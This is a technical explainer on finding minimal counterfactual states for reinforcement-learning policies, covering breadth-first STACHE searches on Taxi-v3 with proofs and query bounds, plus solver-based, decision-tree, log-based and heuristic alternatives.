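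Other factors can only change together. Barocas and colleagues describe a loan applicant who raises her income by changing jobs, which resets her length of employment to zero, so she may still be denied the loan. Taxi would have a similar link if the passenger's row and column were separate factors, because changing only the taxi's position with the passenger aboard would put the passenger both in the taxi and somewhere else. Taxi-v3 avoids this by making "in the taxi" one of the passenger's possible locations. If the choice of factors cannot rule out such contradictions, the developer can add a constraint, as Karimi and colleagues do, and accept only states that satisfy it.

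Wachter and colleagues let each factor vary on its own, even when factors are linked. Their explanations can help people check their records for mistakes, and Wachter and colleagues consider it sensible to treat such mistakes as independent. The same reasoning applies to a taxi with a faulty sensor, which may well report an impossible combination of factors. If the developer asks what the agent would do in a different real situation, she has to keep linked factors consistent and check that the situation can occur.

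### What counts as a flip

The formula for the minimal counterfactual set counts any action other than the original one as a flip. With a foil action a′, the condition π(s′) ≠ π(s₀) becomes π(s′) = a′. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) describes the same adjustment for classifiers as simple, but its effect can be large. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. Telling her how to qualify for a high-interest loan may teach her nothing about how to get a low-interest one.

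For the stuck taxi, the foil would be "pick up". The distance to a foil is never less than ρ*, and if the network doesn't choose "pick up" in any state, no counterfactual exists. As a middle option, the developer can accept any action from a list, such as every action that doesn't drive into a wall.

She also has to decide which parts of the system count as the policy. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* distinguishes a model's prediction from the decision a larger system makes with it. For example, a lender may grant credit to a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. Likewise, a safety filter may replace an action the network chose. To explain what the agent did, she has to query the network and the filter together.

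Ties between actions are another complication. Elashkin and Grumberg's taxi agents are deep Q-networks, which estimate each action's long-term reward, or Q-value, and take the action with the highest estimate. If a taxi has to go one row down and one column right across open squares, it can make either move first, and the true values of the two actions are equal. The choice then depends on tiny errors in the estimates or on the order in which the program lists the actions, so a change from "south" to "east" is technically a flip but has little meaning.

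The simplest remedy is to fix the tie-breaking rule and flag such cases. If the Q-values are available, which requires more than black-box access, the developer can also count a flip only when the new action's Q-value exceeds the original action's by at least a chosen margin in the changed state. *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap between the best action a* and another action a as ΔQ = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a). The paper restricts its method to fully learned policies because a partly trained agent's Q-values are poor predictions of reward. That is less of a problem here, since even inaccurate Q-values determine which action the network takes.

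For a stochastic policy, researchers usually compare the most probable actions in the original and counterfactual states. Olson and colleagues did this with their Atari agents, requiring the foil to be the most probable action in the counterfactual state. This rule can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. The action flips if "forward" falls from 51% to 49% and "left" rises from 49% to 51%, but not if "forward" falls from 95% to 55%. A threshold avoids this, for example by counting a flip whenever the original action's probability drops by at least 20 percentage points.

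Either rule is easy to apply if the policy outputs its probabilities. If the developer can see only sampled actions, she has to submit each state many times to estimate the probabilities. With 100 samples and a true probability near one half, the standard error is five percentage points, so she could not reliably tell 51% from 49%.

If the policy has a memory, h, its action depends on both the state and h. The fair comparison is then between π(s₀, h₀) and π(s′, h₀), where h₀ is the memory at the moment the agent acted. If the developer cannot set the memory directly, she can restart the agent, replay the observations that preceded s₀ and then submit the changed state. A similar problem often arises with Atari agents, even those without a learned memory, because their input usually consists of the last four screens. If she removes an enemy from only the newest screen, the input shows it vanishing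 between two frames.

Holding the memory fixed can also create a mismatch, such as an agent that remembers picking up the blue key but now has the red one. The developer can instead make the memory a factor. A recurrent network's memory may be hundreds of numbers, which are no easier to interpret than pixels, so she needs a readable substitute such as "which key the agent picked up". For each value of that factor, she has to replay a history that fits it. She should compare several histories for each value, because two histories with the same key can leave the network with different memories and lead to different actions.

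## Exact search outward from the state

Once the developer has chosen the factors and the distance, she can find the minimal counterfactual states by trying states in order of distance. She queries every state at distance 1 from the seed state, then every state at distance 2, and so on, stopping at the first distance where the action flips. Elashkin and Grumberg do this with a breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network outward from one point. Here, the points are states, and links join neighbouring states.

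The search has two versions. STACHE-EXACT maps the whole robustness region and every change of action along its edge. STACHE-CUTOFF stops once it has found every minimal counterfactual state.

### Mapping the whole region

A state belongs to the robustness region of s₀ if a chain of neighbours connects it to s₀ and the policy chooses the same action as in s₀ at every state on that chain. Two states with the same action can therefore be in different regions, if every chain between them includes a state where the policy chooses a different action.

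Each step in such a chain changes the description of the state, and the agent may be unable to make that change itself. Changing the taxi's destination from Yellow to Green is one step, although none of the taxi's six actions can do it. Elashkin and Grumberg point out that a region can include states that the agent could never reach from s₀.

STACHE-EXACT keeps a queue of states to try and a record of every state that has ever been in the queue. Both start with only s₀. The search then repeats these steps:

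1. Take the state at the front of the queue and query the policy.
2. If the action is the same as in s₀, add the state to the region. Put each of its neighbours that is not yet on record at the back of the queue.
3. If the action is different, add the state to a list of boundary flips and ignore its neighbours.

The search ends when the queue is empty. The developer then picks the boundary flips with the smallest hybrid distance from s₀, and these are the minimal counterfactual states.

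An invented policy for a delivery robot illustrates how the queue works. The robot drives along a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. Its state has two factors: its square (numerical) and whether it is empty or loaded (categorical). On square 2, the robot turns into a side room to collect a parcel if it is empty. On square 4, it waits at a crossing whether it is empty or loaded. Otherwise it drives forward.

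| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | forward | forward | turn | forward | wait | forward |
| Loaded | forward | forward | forward | forward | wait | forward |

Take the empty robot on square 0 as the seed state. If the search lists the neighbouring squares first and the change of load last, it makes ten queries:

| Query | State | Action | Added to the queue | Steps from s₀ | Hybrid distance |
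|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, empty | forward | 1 empty, 0 loaded | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, empty | forward | 2 empty, 1 loaded | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, loaded | forward | none | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, empty | turn | none | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, loaded | forward | 2 loaded | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2, loaded | forward | 3 loaded | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3, loaded | forward | 4 loaded, 3 empty | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4, loaded | wait | none | 5 | 5 |
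| 9 | 3, empty | forward | 4 empty | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 4, empty | wait | none | 6 | 4 |

The region has seven states and the boundary has three. The nearest boundary flip is the empty robot on square 2, so ρ* = 2. The robot also drives forward in the two states on square 5, but the search never queries them because the crossing separates them from the region.

The last two columns differ for the empty robot on squares 3 and 4. Square 3 is three units from the start, but the direct route passes through square 2, where the empty robot turns. The search therefore has to load the robot, drive it past square 2 and unload it, which takes five steps. This is why it queries the loaded robot on square 4, at distance 5, before the empty robot on square 4, at distance 4.

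Elashkin and Grumberg's proof relies on the search visiting states in order of their distance from s₀. The search does this up to the flip distance, which is all the proof needs, but beyond that it can visit states out of order. A developer who wants to rank the other boundary flips should use the factors to calculate their distances from s₀ rather than rely on the order in which the search found them.

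### Stopping at the nearest flips

If the developer only wants the minimal counterfactual states, most of a large region is irrelevant. STACHE-CUTOFF stores each state in the queue with its number of steps from s₀. At the first flip, it records that state's number of steps as the limit. From then on, it adds no states beyond the limit to the queue and discards any already there without querying them. It still queries the remaining states at the limit, because some may also flip.

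In the corridor, the first three queries are the same as before. The fourth finds the flip on square 2 and sets the limit to 2. The fifth checks the state with the loaded robot on square 1, which is also two steps away. The robot drives forward there, and the state's only new neighbour is three steps away, so the search ends. The five queries find the minimal counterfactual set and the four region states within distance 2.

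If the search had listed the change of load first, it would have reached the loaded robot on square 1 before the flip. It would then have queued the state with the loaded robot on square 2, only to discard it later without querying it. The number of queries would still be five, but the queue would be longer than necessary. In a large state space, the search may store almost the whole next layer before it finds a flip in the current one. The developer can avoid this by querying all the states at one distance before generating any at the next. She can also send each layer to a neural network as a batch, which is usually much faster than querying one state at a time.

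The trained taxi policy's region around s₀ = (0, 0, 0, 2) contains three states that differ only in destination. For this region, STACHE-EXACT makes 22 queries: three for the states themselves, 18 for neighbours in which the taxi or the passenger has moved (six per state), and one for the fourth destination. STACHE-CUTOFF needs only ten, one for the seed state and nine for its neighbours.

With its extra queries, a single run of STACHE-EXACT maps the region and explains every state in it. All the states in a region share the same boundary, and the nearest flips to each of them are always on that boundary. In the corridor, the developer can see that an empty robot on square 3 is one step from turning and one step from waiting, without querying the policy again. So STACHE-EXACT is the better choice when she has several puzzling states close together with the same action.

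### Why the search cannot miss a nearer flip

A breadth-first search that does not continue past flips can miss other flips beyond them, but it never misses a minimal counterfactual state.

Let t be any minimal counterfactual state, so its distance from s₀ is ρ*. We can build a path from s₀ to t by changing one factor at a time towards its value in t. A categorical factor changes in one step, and a numerical factor changes by one unit per step. Each step leads to a neighbour and increases the distance from s₀ by 1, so the path reaches t after ρ* steps.

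Every state before t on this path is at a distance less than ρ*, so by the definition of ρ*, none of them flips the action. They all belong to the robustness region, so the search expands each in turn and eventually puts t in the queue.

Each step between neighbours increases the distance from s₀ by at most 1, so no chain to t is shorter than ρ* steps. The same reasoning applies to every state within distance ρ*, whether or not it flips, so up to that distance the number of steps equals the hybrid distance. The first flip that STACHE-CUTOFF finds must be at distance ρ*. By then, every state at that distance is in the queue, because its predecessor was one layer closer. The search queries them all before it ends, so it returns the complete minimal counterfactual set.

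For example, there are two shortest paths to the state with the taxi one row down and one column right, since either move can come first. If this state is a minimal counterfactual, neither intermediate state can be a flip, because that flip would be nearer. The search will therefore find this state by either path.

Elashkin and Grumberg prove that every state STACHE-EXACT adds to the region belongs there. The search also finds every state in the region, because a chain of same-action neighbours connects each one to s₀. Expanding s₀ queues the next state in the chain, expanding that state queues the one after it, and so on to the end of the chain.

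The proof implies that every state at a distance less than ρ* from the seed state belongs to the region, so a large flip distance guarantees a large region. The reverse is not true, because a region can stretch a long way in one direction and still have a flip right next to the seed state.

If the policy chooses the same action in every state, both searches query the entire state space and return no counterfactuals. This empty result proves that no permitted change of factors would alter the action.

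All of this depends on two assumptions. The permitted values of each numerical factor must be consecutive, so that a path can change the factor one unit at a time. Every combination of permitted values must also be a state, or the intermediate states on a path may not exist. Elashkin and Grumberg build the second assumption into their definition of a factorization.

### Counting the states

The amount of computation STACHE-CUTOFF needs depends on how many states lie within distance ρ*. The developer can calculate that number before making any queries, because it depends on the factors and not on the policy.

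For each factor, she writes a polynomial in which the coefficient of zᵏ is the number of values at distance k from the seed value. With the taxi in the top row, one row is at each distance from 0 to 4, so the polynomial for the row is 1 + z + z² + z³ + z⁴. With the taxi in the leftmost column, the polynomial for the column is the same. The passenger gives 1 + 4z and the destination 1 + 3z, since all their values other than the seed are at distance 1.

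Multiplying powers of z adds their exponents, and the hybrid distance adds up the changes in the factors. In the product of the four polynomials, the coefficient of zᵏ is therefore the number of states at distance k:

(1 + z + z² + z³ + z⁴)² (1 + 4z)(1 + 3z)

The two grid factors multiply to 1 + 2z + 3z² + 4z³ + 5z⁴ + 4z⁵ + 3z⁶ + 2z⁷ + z⁸, and the two categorical factors to 1 + 7z + 12z². The coefficient of z² in the product of these two polynomials, for example, is 29, the sum of 3 states in which only the taxi moves, by two units in total, 2 × 7 = 14 in which the taxi moves one unit and one categorical factor changes, and 12 in which only the two categorical factors change.

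A taxi in the centre square has two rows and two columns at distance 1, and two of each at distance 2, so its row and column polynomials are both 1 + 2z + 2z². The table compares the two positions. The totals give the number of states that STACHE-CUTOFF queries if the flip distance is k.

| Distance k | Corner: states at k | Corner: total up to k | Centre: states at k | Centre: total up to k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
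| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 29 | 39 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 49 | 88 | 112 | 172 |
| 4 | 69 | 157 | 156 | 328 |
| 5 | 87 | 244 | 124 | 452 |
| 6 | 91 | 335 | 48 | 500 |
| 7 | 71 | 406 | – | – |
| 8 | 51 | 457 | – | – |
| 9 | 31 | 488 | – | – |
| 10 | 12 | 500 | – | – |

A search from the centre covers the whole state space within six changes instead of ten. Either search takes very little compute, since no search in Taxi can need more than 500 queries.

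The number of states at each distance grows much faster with more factors. Suppose a state has 20 categorical factors with 10 values each. Each factor contributes 1 + 9z, so the number of states at distance k is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 factors, multiplied by 9ᵏ. The first four layers hold 180, 15,390, 831,060 and 31,788,045 states. If a query takes a millisecond, searching up to distance 3 takes about 14 minutes, up to distance 4 about nine hours, and up to distance 5 about 11 days.

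Memory can run out sooner. Even at one byte per factor, the states at distance 4 take about 640 megabytes, not counting the overhead of the queue and the record. The search also duplicates work, because it generates each state at distance 4 from four different states at distance 3 and has to check the record each time to avoid querying the same state again.

The exact search is therefore practical when the state has few factors or when the nearest flip is close, and the distance to the nearest flip matters more than the size of the state space. The example has 10²⁰ states, but finding a flip at distance 2 takes only 15,571 queries. The number of queries STACHE-EXACT needs depends instead on the size of the region, so if a policy keeps its action across a billion states, STACHE-EXACT needs at least a billion queries, even if the nearest flip is a single change away.

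### Why no black-box method can use fewer queries

For an arbitrary policy, no method can skip any of these states if it must list every minimal counterfactual state and can only query the policy. This follows from the definitions, as shown below, but Elashkin and Grumberg do not state it.

Suppose a method returns its list without querying some state t that is not the seed state and lies within distance ρ*. Let a second policy match the first everywhere except at t, where it flips the original action if the first policy keeps it, and vice versa. Because the method never queried t, it gets the same query results from both policies and returns the same list.

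But the correct lists differ. If t is nearer than ρ*, the first policy cannot flip there, so the second one does, and t becomes the second policy's only minimal counterfactual state. If t is at distance ρ*, it belongs on only one policy's list. The method must therefore be wrong about at least one of the policies.

Any method that is always correct has to query every state within distance ρ* except possibly the seed state, whose action the developer already knows. STACHE-CUTOFF queries exactly those states, once each, so it makes no unnecessary queries. By the same argument, neither does STACHE-EXACT if the task is to list the whole region and its boundary, because changing the action in a single unqueried state would add that state to the region or remove it.

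A developer who needs only one minimal counterfactual state can stop at the first flip. This saves at most the rest of the last layer, because she still has to rule out every nearer state. With 20 factors of 10 values each and a flip distance of 3, she needs at least 15,570 queries besides the seed state, and possibly hundreds of thousands more before she finds the first flip.

Accepting some risk of error doesn't help much either. In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study models with two possible outputs and measure distance by the number of changed features. They construct a model whose nearest counterfactual changes one particular combination of features, which could be any combination of a given size. They show that the chance that any method finds it, including one that guesses at random, is at most the number of queries plus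 one, divided by the number of possible combinations. With 20 yes/no features and a combination of four, there are 4,845 possibilities, so 100 queries give at most about a 2% chance of finding the nearest counterfactual.

The search can test fewer states if the developer knows something about the policy in advance. Blanc and colleagues focus on monotone models, in which increasing a feature can only push the output in one direction. A braking rule might be monotone, for example, if a shorter gap to the car in front never makes the agent stop braking. For a numerical feature of such a model, testing the most extreme value is enough to show whether that feature alone can change the output. The search can therefore skip the values in between, but the counterfactual it finds has the fewest changed features, not necessarily the least total change.

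Even for monotone models, outward search, also called ball search, needs a number of queries that can grow as fast as d^O(Δ), where d is the number of features and Δ is the number that must change. Another algorithm replaces most of the dependence on d with dependence on the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features at any one input that could each change the output on their own. The algorithm builds only the small part of a decision tree that lies close to the seed input's path, so the number of queries depends on d only through log d.

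For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 alarm inputs, all off, and stops if one particular alarm is on. An outward search switches on one alarm at a time and may need 1,000 queries. A developer who knows that exactly one alarm matters can switch on 500 together, see whether the agent stops, and keep halving the group, which takes ten queries. Blanc and colleagues use the same kind of model to show that a search that changes only one feature of an earlier query at a time, as STACHE does, cannot avoid making a number of queries proportional to d.

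This does not contradict the derivation above, because the halving method assumes that the policy is monotone, and the trained Taxi policy is not. It picks up the passenger only when the taxi is on the passenger's square, so if the passenger is at a landmark in the middle of a row, moving the taxi right along that row would change the action to "pick up" and then to something else. Someone debugging an anomaly also has particular reason not to assume that the policy is well behaved.

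### When some combinations are not valid

The proof of correctness requires every combination of factor values to be a state. If some combinations are impossible and the search leaves them out, it can fail without warning.

Suppose the taxi's row and the passenger's row are separate factors and the passenger is aboard, so the two rows must match. With three rows, the only valid states are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The seed state is (0, 0), and the action changes at (1, 1).

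The neighbours of (0, 0) are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither is valid. The search queries the seed state, finds nothing to add to the queue, and halts. It reports a region of one state and no counterfactuals, even though the action flips at distance 2. A developer who doesn't know about the gap will conclude that nothing could have changed the action.

Other gaps can produce a wrong answer that looks normal. Suppose a robot is on square (2, 2) of a 5×5 room, with pillars on (2, 3) and (3, 2). The policy chooses the same action as at (2, 2) on every free square except (3, 3) and (0, 1). The nearest flip is (3, 3), at distance 2, but the pillars block both short paths to it. STACHE-CUTOFF reaches (0, 1) in three steps, stops and reports a flip distance of 3. STACHE-EXACT would continue, reach (3, 3) by going around the pillars, and report the correct distance of 2 after comparing hybrid distances.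 STACHE-EXACT cannot do this in the taxi example, because there is no route around the gap.

The search could instead treat valid states as neighbours when they are separated by the smallest distance between any two valid states, but this fails when the gaps are uneven. In the taxi example the smallest distance is 2, so (1, 1) becomes a neighbour of (0, 0) and the search works. If the valid states are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), however, the smallest distance is 1, and the search still cannot reach (2, 2).

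A more reliable repair drops the links between states. For each distance k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the developer generates all the combinations at that distance, removes the invalid ones, and queries the policy on the rest. She stops at the first distance with a flip and returns every flip found there. Invalid combinations can no longer block the search, because it doesn't have to pass through them.

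To generate the combinations, she divides k among the factors in every possible way, as in the polynomial count. For k = 2 in Taxi, the change could be two rows, a row and a column, a row and a new destination, or a new passenger location and a new destination. Each combination comes up only once, so she needs neither a queue nor a record of earlier states, and memory is no longer a problem. If the valid states are few enough to list, sorting them by distance and querying them in that order is even simpler.

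The order of the two checks depends on which is faster. If checking validity is slow, for example because it means running the environment, the developer can query the policy first and then check validity only for the states that change its action. This assumes that the policy can take an impossible state as input. That holds for a network that takes four numbers, but it may not hold for a policy that takes a rendered MiniGrid room, since the developer might be unable to build an impossible room to render.

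### Asking for a particular action

A similar failure occurs when the developer asks for a foil action. Neither STACHE algorithm takes a foil as input, and picking the foil out of the boundary flips afterwards doesn't always work.

Suppose a state has one numerical factor with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, for which the policy chooses actions A, A, B and C, respectively. The seed state is 0, and the developer wants to know what would have made the agent choose C. STACHE-EXACT queries 0 and 1, which both give A, and then 2, which gives B. Since B is a flip, the search does not expand 2, so it never queries 3. The boundary therefore contains no state with action C, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the policy never chooses C.

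To fix this, the search expands every state whose action is not C. It then passes through the B state and finds C at distance 3. The earlier proof still works with one change. Every state nearer than the nearest C state has an action other than C, so the search expands all of them and cannot stop before reaching C. For the stuck taxi, the search expands every state in which the network does anything other than pick up. If the developer accepts any action from a list, the search expands every state whose action is not on the list.

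The search has to check every state up to the nearest foil. If the untrained taxi network never chooses "pick up", the search has to go through all 500 states to confirm this.

In a small environment, the developer may as well find the nearest state for every action in one search. She checks states in order of increasing distance, as in the repair for invalid combinations. For each action, she records the smallest distance at which the policy chooses it and all the states at that distance where it does. She stops when she has seen every action or run out of states. For Taxi, this takes at most 500 queries and gives up to five answers, one for each action the taxi could have taken instead.

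## Search when there are too many states to enumerate

Outward search can take days if a state has many factors and the nearest flip is far away. No exact method that only queries the policy can do better for an arbitrary policy. A developer with a problem this large needs either more information about the policy or a weaker guarantee.

| What she has | Method | What she learns about ρ* |
|---|---|---|
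| The network's weights | Constraint solver | Its exact value, if the solver finishes |
| A policy in the form of a decision tree | Distance to each leaf | Its exact value, quickly |
| Logged states | Nearest logged state with another action | An upper bound |
| Queries alone | One-factor-at-a-time or evolutionary search | An upper bound, if the search finds a flip |

The upper bounds follow from the definition of ρ*, because the flip distance is at most the distance to any state that flips the action.

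### With the network's weights

A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy mathematical constraints. If the constraints describe the network itself, the solver can rule out large groups of states at once, so the minimum number of queries no longer applies.

Let f_a(s) be the network's score for action a in state s, and suppose the policy takes the action with the highest score. For each action a other than the original action a₀, the developer solves this problem:

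minimise d(s, s₀) subject to f_a(s) ≥ f_a₀(s)

Taxi has six actions, so she solves five problems, and the smallest of the five distances is ρ*. Every state that flips the action is a candidate in at least one of these problems, because its new action scores at least as high as a₀. The solution to the problem for "west" may be a state where the taxi drives east, if east scores higher still, but that is also a flip. For a foil action, she solves only one problem, which requires the foil to score at least as high as every other action.

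If two actions tie, the policy may still choose a₀, so she should query the policy on each solution and exclude any state where it does. She can list the rest of the minimal counterfactual set by excluding each state she finds from all five problems and solving again until the distance exceeds ρ*. Karimi and colleagues exclude each earlier solution with a clause that requires new solutions to differ from it in at least one factor.

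MACE finds nearest counterfactuals for classifiers by repeatedly testing whether a counterfactual exists within distance δ, using binary search to narrow δ down. For each test, it translates the model and the distance into a logical formula, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether any values make the formula true. Because each negative result is a proof, MACE returns both a counterfactual and a distance within which none exists. In Taxi, the hybrid distance is a whole number no greater than 10, so four tests would be enough to determine ρ*.

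The questions can take a long time to answer. For a neural network with just two hidden layers of ten neurons, MACE's average run times ranged from about a minute to more than 12 hours, depending on the data set, the distance and the precision. (Karimi and colleagues' own summary says three hours at most, but their table has higher averages.)

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, made this much faster by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The difficult part is the ReLU neuron, which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They describe its output ẑ with four inequalities:

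ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u·δ, ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

Here δ is either 0 or 1 (not MACE's distance), and l and u are lower and upper bounds on z. The inequalities force ẑ to equal z when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. A categorical factor becomes one 0/1 variable per value, with the variables summing to 1.

A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of switches, but most cannot occur near the seed state. For example, a neuron might have z = 4 − 3·row + 2·loaded, with row and loaded both 0 in the seed state. Within distance 1, z is at least 1, so the neuron is always on and needs no switch. If row can be anything up to 4, z can fall to −8, so the neuron needs a switch. Two of Mohammadi and colleagues' three methods therefore start with a very small distance, double it until they find a counterfactual, and then refine the distance by binary search.

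They compared the approach with DiCE, which follows the gradient of the network's output towards a different result. DiCE found more distant counterfactuals and failed on 2 of 500 people in one data set, but it scaled better to larger networks. On those networks, rounding problems sometimes caused the mixed-integer programs to return no counterfactual or one that was too far away. Querying the policy at the returned state shows whether the action really changes, but not whether the solver missed a nearer state. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest comparing the results of two of their formulations.

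To adapt these methods to a policy, a developer also has to encode the step that turns the factors into the network's input. For a MiniGrid policy trained on the default observations, this requires constraints that define the whole array of tiles in terms of the factors.

### Solvers applied to trained agents

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) applied a solver directly to reinforcement learning policies for two tasks, GridWorld and TurtleBot. In GridWorld, the network takes eight inputs (the agent's coordinates, the target's coordinates and obstacle sensor readings) and picks one of four moves. TurtleBot is a robot navigation task with nine inputs and three actions.

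For a single decision, the tool looks for sets of inputs that can change the action. It tests every input alone, then every pair, and so on, skipping any set that contains a smaller set already found to change the action. For each set, it holds the other inputs fixed and uses Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to check whether changing the inputs in the set could produce a different action. With eight inputs, there are at most 255 sets to test.

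Bassan and colleagues instead used these sets to find the fewest inputs that guarantee the agent's actions over several steps. Those inputs must include at least one member of every set that can change an action, because otherwise the whole set could still vary and change it. In GridWorld, their fastest method that guarantees the smallest number of inputs took 39 seconds on average and finished in 99.7% of 931 cases. The method that encodes all the steps as one large network finished in 29.8%.

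The sets are minimal in the number of inputs, but the values of those inputs may be far from their values in the seed state. To find ρ* with the same verifier, a developer could let all the inputs vary, limit the hybrid distance to k, and raise k from 1 until the action changes. Elashkin and Grumberg suggest using SMT solvers to speed up STACHE in future work. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses optimisation, but it searches for the smallest change to the agent's actions rather than to the state.

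### Why networks are harder than simpler policies

Better solvers are unlikely to eliminate long run times. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) covers models with yes/no features and two outputs. It proves that deciding whether changing at most k features can change the output is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even those with only a few layers. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. A policy with two actions and yes/no factors is one of these models, so the problem is at least as hard for policies in general.

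This result concerns the worst case, so a solver may still handle a particular network quickly. Depth also appears to matter. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a further assumption from complexity theory and with limited precision in the weights, the question is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36.

The smallest change that alters the decision is easy to find for a perceptron, which is a network without hidden layers. Suppose an agent brakes when 4·obstacle + 3·wet + 2·dark + 1·passenger is at least 5, and all four factors are currently 1, so the sum is 10. Removing the obstacle lowers the sum more than any other single change, but it leaves 6, so the agent still brakes. Making the road dry as well leaves 3, and the agent stops braking. The smallest change therefore involves two factors.

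The same shortcut works for the hybrid distance if every action's score is a weighted sum of the factors. Each unit of distance then changes the gap between two scores by a fixed amount, so the developer can make the most effective changes first. She repeats this for each alternative action and keeps the smallest distance.

A related problem is finding how far the state can move without changing the action. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that this is as hard as finding counterfactuals, and that it is again easier for perceptrons than for networks with hidden layers.

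### With a decision tree

Decision trees are also easy to search. A tree tests one factor at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. The tests on the way to a leaf define a range for each numerical factor and a list of permitted values for each categorical one. Each factor's condition doesn't depend on the others, so the developer can find the smallest change to each factor separately and add these changes to get the distance to the leaf.

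Take the stuck taxi's state, s₀ = (0, 0, 0, 2), and suppose the policy is this invented tree with four leaves:

| Conditions | Action | Distance from s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Row at most 2, column at most 1 | north | 0 |
| Row at most 2, column at least 2 | west | 2 |
| Row at least 3, passenger not in taxi | east | 3 |
| Row at least 3, passenger in taxi | south | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The nearest leaf with another action is two columns away, so ρ* = 2 and the minimal counterfactual state is (0, 2, 0, 2). The computation needed grows with the number of leaves, regardless of the number of states. To find a counterfactual for a particular foil action, the developer searches only the leaves with that action.

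If branches can merge again, the tree becomes a decision diagram, which may have far too many paths to check one by one. Barceló and colleagues give a method for diagrams that never test the same feature twice on a path. The developer starts at the leaves and works back towards the root, recording at each node the fewest changes needed to reach a different output from there. A leaf with a different output gets 0, and a leaf with the original output gets infinity. At every other node, the developer adds 1 to the value of the branch that the current state would not take, then records the smaller of the two branches' values. The root's value is the fewest changes to the current state that would change the output.

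A random forest combines the votes of many trees, so the distance to a leaf in one tree is no longer enough to determine the action. MACE can handle forests, and it took less than two minutes on average in Karimi and colleagues' tests.

All this is exact only if the tree is the policy. Saulières counts ten works that train an agent's policy as a decision tree and 17 that train a tree to imitate an existing policy. If an imitating tree matches a taxi network in 99% of the 500 states, it is still wrong in five, and one of those may be right next to the seed state, where the error matters.

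The developer should therefore query the original policy in both the seed state and the state the tree suggests. If the original policy's actions differ, the distance between the two states is an upper bound on ρ*. ρ* may be smaller, since the original policy may change its action in a nearer state where the tree does not. If the actions are the same, she can move on to the tree's next nearest candidate.

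### With logged states

A developer who has a log of states the agent has visited can calculate the distance from the seed state to each one and pick the nearest with a different action. This takes one pass through the log and no queries if the log records what the current policy chose. Logs from training usually don't, because agents often take random actions while they learn and the policy keeps changing. The developer can still use those states, but has to query the final policy on them.

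The result is closer to ρ* when the log covers the state space well. Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with the equivalent method for classifiers, which returns the nearest person in the data set who received a different prediction. For neural networks and a distance that adds up the changes, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 93% closer in a data set of 45,222 people with 12 features. They were 3% closer in a data set of 5,278 people with five features, presumably because the records already covered most of the plausible combinations.

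An agent's log may have worse gaps than either, since a competent agent encounters only a narrow set of situations. If a taxi always takes the shortest route, its log doesn't show what it would do elsewhere.

The developer can also run more queries starting from the logged state, moving its factors back towards their seed values one unit at a time and keeping each change that preserves the flip. This often brings the state much closer to the seed, although the order of the changes can affect the final state.

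A logged flip also shortens an exact search. Suppose a state has 20 factors with 10 values each, and the nearest logged flip is at distance 3. To prove that this flip is a minimal counterfactual state, the search only has to check the 15,570 states at distances 1 and 2. It has to check the 831,060 states at distance 3 only if the goal is to find the complete minimal counterfactual set.

### With queries alone

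The search that takes the least computation changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their seed values. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling and Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a simulated bomb disposal task. The agent sees the type of bomb, the distance to its teammates and the remaining time, and either defuses the bomb alone or calls for help. The search moves each variable step by step until the action changes, and the number of steps is used to measure how important that variable was to the decision. For instance, if time is the most important variable and the agent recommends working alone, the system tells the user that calling for help may take too long.

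Changing one factor at a time to each of its other values takes 15 queries in Taxi and 180 with 20 factors of 10 values each. This search covers every state at distance 1, so if the nearest flip it finds is at distance 1 or 2, that distance is exactly ρ*. If the nearest flip it finds is farther away, there may be a nearer one that changes several factors.

Li and colleagues call their search heuristic, and it can miss every flip. Suppose a car drives only if the light is green and the road is clear:

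| Light | Road | Action |
|---|---|---|
| red | blocked | wait |
| green | blocked | wait |
| red | clear | wait |
| green | clear | drive |

When the light is red and the road is blocked, changing either one alone doesn't change the action, so the search finds nothing. The flip distance is 2, because both must change. A developer who took the result at face value would conclude that neither the light nor the road mattered, even though the action depends on both.

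Taxi has the same problem when the developer asks for a foil. If the taxi is at (1, 1), the passenger is waiting at Red in the corner, and the policy picks up only on the passenger's square, both the row and the column have to change before the policy chooses "pick up". A search that changes only one factor at a time would find no state where it does, which would wrongly suggest that none exists.

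Evolutionary search can change several factors at once. It starts with random variations on the seed state and queries the policy on each. It keeps the best candidates, those that flip the action and stay close to the seed state, and produces new ones by altering some of their factors or combining two candidates. In the driving example, it could combine the green light from one candidate with the clear road from another and find the flip that the one-factor search missed.

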